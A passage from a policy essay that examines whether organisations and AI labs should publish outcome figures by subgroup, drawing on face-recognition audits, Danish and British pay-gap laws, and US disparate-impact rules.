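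Labs usually report results by language as scores on translated exams. GPT-5 answered about 91% of the questions correctly in Spanish and 81% in Yoruba, according to its system card. The lower score is a warning that Yoruba speakers may get worse answers, but exams don't measure how often the model gives those users wrong advice or refuses their harmless requests. Google's card for Gemini 3 Pro (2025) gives a single figure for safety across languages, expressed as a change from an earlier model, so readers cannot see which languages improved.

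AI labs usually don't break down information about real use by subgroup. Anthropic's transparency pages give total numbers of banned accounts, appeals and successful appeals. OpenAI and Google publish reports on misuse by hackers and propagandists, often arranged by the country behind a campaign, but these cover selected cases, not every account the company closed. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) estimates that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's real responses show signs of political bias, but this outcome rate covers all users together.

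The Foundation Model Transparency Index, an academic project, scores AI developers on what they disclose. In the 2025 edition, by Wan, Klyman and colleagues, companies averaged about 40 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. The drop partly reflects new indicators and newly included companies, so it does not necessarily mean that each company became more secretive. Companies disclosed least about their training data, their computing power, and how people used their models and with what effects.

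### OpenAI's study of users' names

OpenAI has shown that a lab can measure differences between groups using real requests. ChatGPT can remember a user's name, which often suggests their sex or ethnic background. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel et al., 2024) compared ChatGPT's responses to the same request when the user had different names. OpenAI used another model to look for differences across millions of real requests, so that staff did not have to read private conversations.

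In one example, when asked for five simple projects for "ECE", an older model suggested early childhood education projects to a user named Jessica and electrical and computer engineering projects to one named William. Overall, the study found no difference in the quality of answers between groups. Harmful stereotypes linked to the user's name appeared in about one response in 1,000 on average, and in about one in 100 for the worst combinations of model and task. Open-ended tasks such as writing stories produced the most stereotypes.

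Because both versions start from the same request, differences in what men and women ask cannot explain the result. This avoids the argument over control variables that complicates mortgage data. But the design also excludes some important differences. If one group asks more medical questions, and ChatGPT often gets those wrong, that group will receive more bad answers even if names have no effect.

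The study covered English-language requests, two genders and four racial groups, using names chosen for their associations in the United States. The ratings of the model used to judge the responses matched those of human raters more than 90% of the time for gender stereotypes, but less often for racial ones. OpenAI could move from a single study toward regular reporting by repeating the measurement for each new model and publishing the results in a fixed format.

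### What an outcome report from a lab could contain

Language is the most practical place to start, because a lab can detect it without asking users about themselves. The lab could randomly sample real requests in each language and have fluent reviewers mark which were harmless. The wrongful refusal rate would be the share of these that the model refused. Automated tools could select and anonymise the requests first, but reviewers would need to check that the tools worked equally well in every language.

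The same report could include bans, but appeals alone would be a poor measure of how many bans were mistaken. Suppose a lab bans 1,000 English-speaking and 1,000 Swahili-speaking users.

| Language | Bans | Appeals | Bans reversed | Reversals per appeal | Reversals per ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1,000 | 200 | 60 | 30% | 6% |
| Swahili | 1,000 | 40 | 12 | 30% | 1.2% |

The same share of appeals succeeds in each language, but a smaller share of bans is reversed for Swahili speakers. This may be because they appealed less often, as the form was in English, rather than because the lab was more careful with them. Reviewing a random sample of bans in each language would give a better estimate of how many were wrong.

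Labs have reasonable objections to reporting by other characteristics. They usually don't know a user's race or disability, and asking would mean collecting sensitive data from people who came for help with something unrelated. Estimating these characteristics from names would introduce errors and privacy risks, which led Airbnb to build a complex system for a much narrower question. A lab could instead recruit volunteers who state their characteristics and share their conversations, though they may not be typical users.

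A second objection is that a chatbot mostly produces text, so there is no single decision to count. For example, a mediocre answer to a question about rent is not an approval or a rejection. This limits what a table can cover, but it can still include refusals, bans and age checks, which are definite decisions that the lab controls.

A stronger objection is that a lab may not see the outcomes of decisions its customers make with its model. Many businesses build the model into their own products, adding their own instructions and data. If an employer uses such a product to rank job applicants, the employer knows who got an interview, while the lab may see only the text that passed through its servers. Some contracts bar the lab from keeping even that text. So it makes more sense for the employer to report outcomes, as it does under New York City's hiring law. The lab could still report on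 its own chatbot and on the bans it imposes on customers.

The main state laws on advanced AI, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, focus on catastrophic risks and serious safety incidents and do not require developers to report outcomes by subgroup. SB 53 does require developers to list the languages that a new model supports. A developer could meet this requirement even if its model wrongly refused three times as many harmless requests in one of those languages as in English.

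## Who acts on published figures, and with what effect

The fifth premise in the case for publication is that someone who can act on the figures reads them and does so. Customers can take their business elsewhere, and a company that fears for its reputation can improve before they do. Managers can discover a fault they had overlooked. People who lost out can sue, and regulators can investigate.

### When disclosure changes behaviour

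Fung, Weil and colleagues (2004) studied eight American disclosure laws in *The Political Economy of Transparency* and described how they work as a cycle. A law makes an organisation publish something. Users notice it and change what they do, and the organisation notices that change and responds. The cycle can finish without serving the law's purpose. For example, a shopper may read a nutrition label and pick biscuits that are low in calories but high in saturated fat, which does not lower their risk of heart disease.

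Fung and colleagues find that people use information if it helps them get what they want, reaches them when and where they decide, and makes sense to them. Organisations respond if users' choices affect something they value, such as profit or reputation. The Los Angeles scheme that has required restaurants to display a hygiene grade in the window since 1997 meets all these conditions. Early research found that restaurants with high grades earned more and that fewer people went to hospital with food poisoning. Daniel Ho and colleagues later re-analysed the data and attributed the fall in illness to the end of a salmonella outbreak. Even this textbook case is therefore better evidence that diners responded to the grades than that their health improved.

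In *Full Disclosure*, Fung, Graham and Weil (2007) compared eighteen disclosure policies and found that the published information was often incomplete, incomprehensible or irrelevant to the people it was meant for. Subgroup figures are especially likely to be irrelevant, because many of the people they describe have little choice over which AI system makes decisions about them.

| Reader | Do the figures arrive in time? | Is there an alternative? | Does the organisation lose if the reader leaves? |
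|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant customer | Yes, in the window | Yes | Yes |
| Mortgage applicant | Only if someone has analysed the public file | Usually | Yes, if it would have approved the loan |
| Job applicant | Rarely | Sometimes, but other employers may use the same software | Rarely, if it has plenty of applicants |
| Welfare claimant | Rarely | No | No, and it may save money |

Fung and colleagues report that labels on hazardous substances at work had little impact, partly because workers had few other jobs to choose from. Job applicants also have few alternatives, and welfare claimants have none, since only one agency can pay them.

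People who avoid an organisation because of its published figures can make those figures look better. Suppose 100 of the group B applicants whom our lender would have rejected read its figures and apply elsewhere. Its impact ratio rises from 0.75 to 1.00, just as it would if the lender had discouraged them from applying.

Subgroup figures have an effect mostly through readers who act for other people, such as journalists, charities, unions, lawyers and regulators. Organisations may also respond before the figures are published. Fung and colleagues note that American manufacturers promised drastic cuts in toxic pollution nearly a year before the first figures on their emissions came out.

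### What happened when auditors named companies

The best-known evidence from AI concerns software that guesses a person's sex from a photo. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested products from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii on photos of members of parliament. They sent the companies the results in December 2017 and publicly named the companies in February 2018.

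In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) repeated the first audit's test in August 2018 and added two companies, Amazon and Kairos. The table shows the difference between each product's highest and lowest subgroup error rates.

| Company | Named in the first audit? | Gap in May 2017, in percentage points | Gap in August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Yes | 34.4 | 16.7 |
| Megvii | Yes | 33.7 | 3.6 |
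| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4 |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5 |

In 2018 every product was least accurate for darker-skinned women and most accurate for lighter-skinned men. The named companies later narrowed their gaps almost entirely by making fewer mistakes about women and darker-skinned people, without becoming less accurate for any other group.

The comparison cannot show that Amazon and Kairos improved more slowly, because there are no 2017 results for either company. But Amazon's later record supports the idea that naming mattered. After the 2019 paper named Amazon, the company released a new version, and *Saving Face* (2020) measured its gap at 0.5 points on a set of celebrity photos. On the same photos, the gap was 19.1 points for Clarifai, which had not been publicly audited.

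The improvement was narrow, however. *Saving Face* found large disparities in other tasks and suggests that companies may fix only the task that auditors have publicly tested. Similarly, some schools concentrated on pupils just below the pass mark.

The companies' own figures were also a poor substitute for an outside test. IBM reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women after its update, while Raji and Buolamwini measured 17%. IBM had counted only guesses its software made with at least 99% confidence.

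These companies met Fung's conditions unusually well. Their customers were software developers who could switch to a competitor, and the press could compare the products side by side. An employer that uses software to reject applicants faces no similar threat from the people it rejects. The audits also tested the products on chosen photos, so they show how companies respond to bad publicity about a product rather than to regularly published figures on real decisions.

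### Later federal tests of face recognition

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) now publishes a permanent comparison of algorithms for a different task, deciding whether two photos show the same person. Companies submit their software voluntarily. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* lists each algorithm by name and compares its false matches by age, sex and region of birth.

The gaps remain after a decade of attention. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* (2026) reports that the most accurate system in March 2025 produced 358 times as many false matches for West African women over 65 as for Eastern European men aged 35 to 50. That ratio compares two extreme groups and rests on noisy estimates. Among the ten best systems, the average false match rate for all West Africans was about 23 times the rate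 for Eastern Europeans.

The federation also followed eight companies that had each submitted at least four versions. It compared false matches between West Africans and Eastern Europeans, women and men, and older and younger people. Toshiba, Idemia and Rank One Computing reduced all three ratios over time, SenseTime's grew, and the other four companies had mixed results. The chief scientist of one leading company told the federation that NIST's tests had helped the company find and reduce such differences.

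Regular publication therefore seems to help companies that want to improve, but it does not make the others improve. A company whose ratio has grown may still make fewer mistakes about everyone because its software has become much more accurate overall, so customers who mainly want accuracy may have no reason to leave.

### Pay gaps in Denmark and Britain

Pay-gap reporting offers better evidence on cause and effect, because the laws apply only to employers above a certain size and researchers can compare them with smaller ones. A 2006 Danish law requires firms with at least 35 employees to report pay by gender to their staff. *Do Firms Respond to Gender Pay Gap Transparency?* (Bennedsen, Simintzi and colleagues, 2022) found that the law reduced the gap by about 2 percentage points, or 13%.

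In their 2019 working paper, Bennedsen and colleagues compared people in firms that had 35 to 50 employees before the law with people in firms that had 20 to 34. Men's pay grew 1.7 percentage points more slowly in the larger firms. Women's grew 0.3 points faster, a difference small enough to be due to chance. If these estimates are accurate, slower growth in men's pay accounted for about 85% of the change in the pay gap.

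The firms covered by the law also hired more women and promoted more of them to better-paid positions. Average pay per employee fell, but profits did not rise, possibly because staff became less productive. Bennedsen and colleagues found lower productivity in only some of their analyses.

The law required figures only for occupations in which a firm employed at least ten men and ten women. Many firms with 35 to 50 staff would not have had such an occupation, so the effect on firms that had to report may have been larger than the average. Alternatively, as Bennedsen and colleagues suggest, some firms may have acted because they expected stricter equal-pay laws.

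Since April 2018, Britain has gone further by requiring employers with at least 250 staff to publish their pay gaps, partly in the hope of shaming them into action. The economist Jack Blundell compared employers on either side of that threshold and found that the gap narrowed by about 1.6 percentage points, again mainly because men's pay fell behind.

The two effects are similar in size, even though Danish firms had to inform only their own employees. This is some evidence that measuring a gap and telling the people affected can have as much effect as telling the public. The comparison is imperfect because the British employers were much larger and the two countries set pay differently.

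Both laws narrowed the published pay gap, but whether they improved pay decisions depends on why men had earned more. If firms had been overpaying men because men bargained harder, slowing men's raises corrected the overpayment. Otherwise, it mostly made men worse off.

### When a gap has legal consequences

A published gap is most useful in court where the law prohibits unjustified disparate impact. Bains explains in *When Machines Discriminate* that a practice with a disparate impact is lawful only if it serves a substantial and important interest and there is no less discriminatory way to serve it. A claimant can therefore start by showing the gap, and the organisation then has to justify its practice. If the law prohibits only intentional discrimination, a rejected applicant must show why the organisation acted as it did, and an impact ratio provides little evidence of its reasons.

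In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". The order binds agencies, but it cannot repeal a statute or determine how courts interpret one. Several changes to federal rules have followed.

| Measure | Effect | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14281 (April 2025) | Tells agencies to drop disparate-impact enforcement and repeal rules that support it | Agencies are still carrying it out |
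| Justice Department rule (December 2025) | Repeals the department's disparate-impact rules for recipients of federal money | Final; the department took no public comment |
| CFPB lending rule (April 2026) | Removes disparate impact from the regulation on equal credit opportunity | Effective date was 21 July 2026; courts may read the statute differently |
| EEOC hiring guidelines | The agency plans to withdraw the four-fifths rule and related guidance | Withdrawal planned to take effect in January 2027 |
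| Guidance from 14 state attorneys general (September 2026) | States that disparate-impact law remains enforceable | Explains existing law and creates no new rights |

The repeal of the rules for federally funded programmes leaves the largest gap in enforcement. According to The Leadership Conference's *Disparate Impact in AI Accountability Sources*, the Supreme Court ruled in 2001 that private individuals cannot sue under such rules, so only the federal government could enforce them. Before the repeal, a patient who found a racial disparity in a table published by a federally funded hospital could not have sued under the rules but could have complained to the department.

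In lending, the CFPB has concluded in a final rule that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act's ban on discriminating "on the basis of" race does not cover the effects of an action, as KPMG's *CFPB Final Rules* (2026) explains. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) says it remains unclear whether courts will agree. The rule also narrows the ban on discouraging people from applying, even though discouraging applications is one of the easiest ways to improve an impact ratio. The consumer law group NCLC objects to both changes in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* (2026).

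Mortgage applicants can also bring disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, as the Supreme Court held in 2015. Job applicants can bring them under Title VII, which Congress amended in 1991 to include the doctrine.

States can also act under their own laws. In their *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections* (2026), the attorneys general of Massachusetts, New York, California and eleven other states say that neither the president nor a federal agency can rewrite civil rights statutes. They also recommend that organisations collect data to check that their practices are fair. In 2025, Massachusetts reached a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student-loan company, over its use of AI and other practices.

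State law is also at some risk. Bains reports that Trump asked Congress to override state AI laws, including disparate-impact statutes, and in December 2025 told federal agencies to argue that existing federal law already overrides them.

Lawsuits over automated decisions have so far depended little on published tables. Rental applicants with housing vouchers sued the screening company SafeRent and won a settlement. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a job applicant sued a company whose software many employers use to screen candidates, and in 2025 the judge provisionally let the case proceed on behalf of other applicants. The judge also ordered Workday to list the employers that had switched on one of its AI tools. With a public register, the applicants could have learned which employers these were before going to court.

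### Does liability make firms balance their numbers?

Critics of disparate-impact liability, including the Trump administration, say it pushes organisations to treat people differently by race so that their figures look equal. The lender in the example needed twelve more group B approvals to reach an impact ratio of 0.80. If each of those loans had an expected loss of $20,000, the lender would expect to lose $240,000. Proving in court that its credit standard was justified might cost a million dollars, even if it won. The lender could therefore save money by lowering a fair standard for twelve people because of their race.

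Defenders reply that the law does not require equal numbers. An organisation can keep a practice that causes a gap if it needs the practice and has no fairer alternative, and choosing twelve borrowers by race would itself be illegal. Bains argues that laws against intentional discrimination cannot deal with most AI systems, because developers rarely set out to discriminate and outsiders usually cannot inspect the software. Liability also gives developers a reason to test for disparities and look for a better model before anyone is harmed.

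The critics are right that a fair organisation may prefer to change a number rather than justify it, particularly if regulators treat 0.80 as a pass mark. But that temptation would remain without liability. The Danish law did not require firms to narrow their pay gaps, but firms still did so, mainly by slowing the growth of men's pay.

The defenders have the better argument about hidden rules. In the health-care case from the second section, no one had to intend discrimination for an algorithm to pass over sick Black patients, so a law confined to intent would hardly have applied. Disparate-impact liability is not the only way to reach unintended discrimination, though, because legislators could require organisations to test their systems and correct unjustified gaps, whether or not anyone sues. Such a duty would still require some way to tell which gaps are unjustified, so the argument over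 control variables would remain.

### Lawsuits, misreading and cost

A common objection to publication is that it gives plaintiffs evidence, so organisations will avoid measuring outcomes at all. The small number of employers that have posted audits under New York's hiring law suggests that this worry is realistic. The objection is stronger against voluntary publication than against an enforced duty, because organisations under such a duty have to measure anyway.

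Legislators could also reduce the legal risk. American credit law keeps the results of some voluntary tests, such as those using mystery shoppers, out of court if the lender corrects what it finds. A reporting law could similarly give organisations a year to correct a gap before anyone could use the first published figure against them. People harmed during that year would lose part of their remedy, so the protection should be short and exclude organisations that leave the problem in place.

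Another objection is that the public will misread the figures, and some people will. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) gives an example in which a system that searches a photo database makes about 200 times as many false matches for East Asian women as for Eastern European women. As with police watchlists, part of the difference comes from the database, which contains 94,115 East Asian women and only 27,994 Eastern European women. If false matches rise in proportion to those numbers, the database accounts for a factor of about 3.4 and the software for the remaining factor of about 60.

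NIST tries to keep its figures from misleading readers by publishing the make-up of the database and warning against applying the ratio to other databases. Organisations can also explain who is in their figures and what else might cause a gap between groups. Keeping the figures secret would mislead people too, since they would have to judge the software from individual stories and the company's own claims.

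Cost is the hardest objection to answer for small organisations. Opponents of pay reporting in California said it added paperwork, had little practical use and invaded employees' privacy. *The Efficacy of Information Policy*, an economist's review of *Full Disclosure*, cites evidence that government failure may cost considerably more than market failure.

Reporting rules usually exempt organisations below a certain size, such as 35 employees in Denmark and 250 in Britain. Reporting a mortgage application costs small American lenders about ninety times as much as it costs large ones, and small organisations' figures are also the noisiest. An exemption therefore saves the most money where the figures are least informative, but it leaves people in some towns without data on their main lender.

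Reporting on automated decisions can cost less when many small employers rent the same software, because the vendor already holds the recommendations it made for each of them. The vendor could calculate every client's figures with one program and publish a combined report showing how many clients have a large gap between subgroups. Each employer would only need to supply data the vendor lacks, such as whom it hired.

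### Public tables, confidential filing and research access

The usual alternatives to a public table are a confidential report to a regulator and controlled access for researchers. The choice among these arrangements affects who does which part of the oversight.

| Arrangement | Who can detect a gap | Who can verify the figures | Who can act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public table | Anyone, if the table is detailed enough | Usually nobody outside the organisation | Customers, journalists, plaintiffs and any regulator |
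| Confidential filing | The regulator | The regulator, by inspecting records | The regulator |
| Independent research access | Approved researchers | The same researchers, if they can link other records | Nobody directly, until the researchers publish |

A confidential filing is the most useful form of reporting for an examiner who has full records and the power to demand changes. But if the regulator stops this work, as the EEOC may do with employers' workforce reports, nobody else can continue it.

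The CFPB can use its confidential file to identify mortgage lenders with gaps between groups that the public file cannot explain, but under its new rule it will no longer pursue unintentional discrimination under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Private plaintiffs and state attorneys general may still be willing to, but they must choose which lender to pursue using only the public file. An attorney general can then demand the missing records from the lender, and a plaintiff can request them once a case is under way.

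Researchers can find things that probably wouldn't come out of a table or an examination. A Danish firm's figures would have shown its pay gap shrinking, but Bennedsen and colleagues found that the main cause was slower pay rises for men. They could tell because they had national records of individual workers' pay, including at firms too small to report. But research is slow. Their first paper came out thirteen years after Denmark passed the law, and an AI model may be in use for only one or two years.

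NIST's face recognition programme tests software on photos that companies cannot see, which makes the results hard to game, and publishes the results under each company's name. NIST can verify the figures itself, and customers, journalists and legislators can act on them. But it cannot make a company take part or improve, and it measures how the software performs in tests, not in use.

A reporting system for real decisions could work similarly. Organisations would file individual records with a statistics office, which would calculate and publish a standard table for each organisation by name. Researchers and state authorities would have controlled access to the underlying records. If a federal regulator stopped looking for unintended discrimination, a state attorney general could still use those records to decide which lenders to investigate. But the office would need strong security, because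 one breach could expose millions of people's applications.
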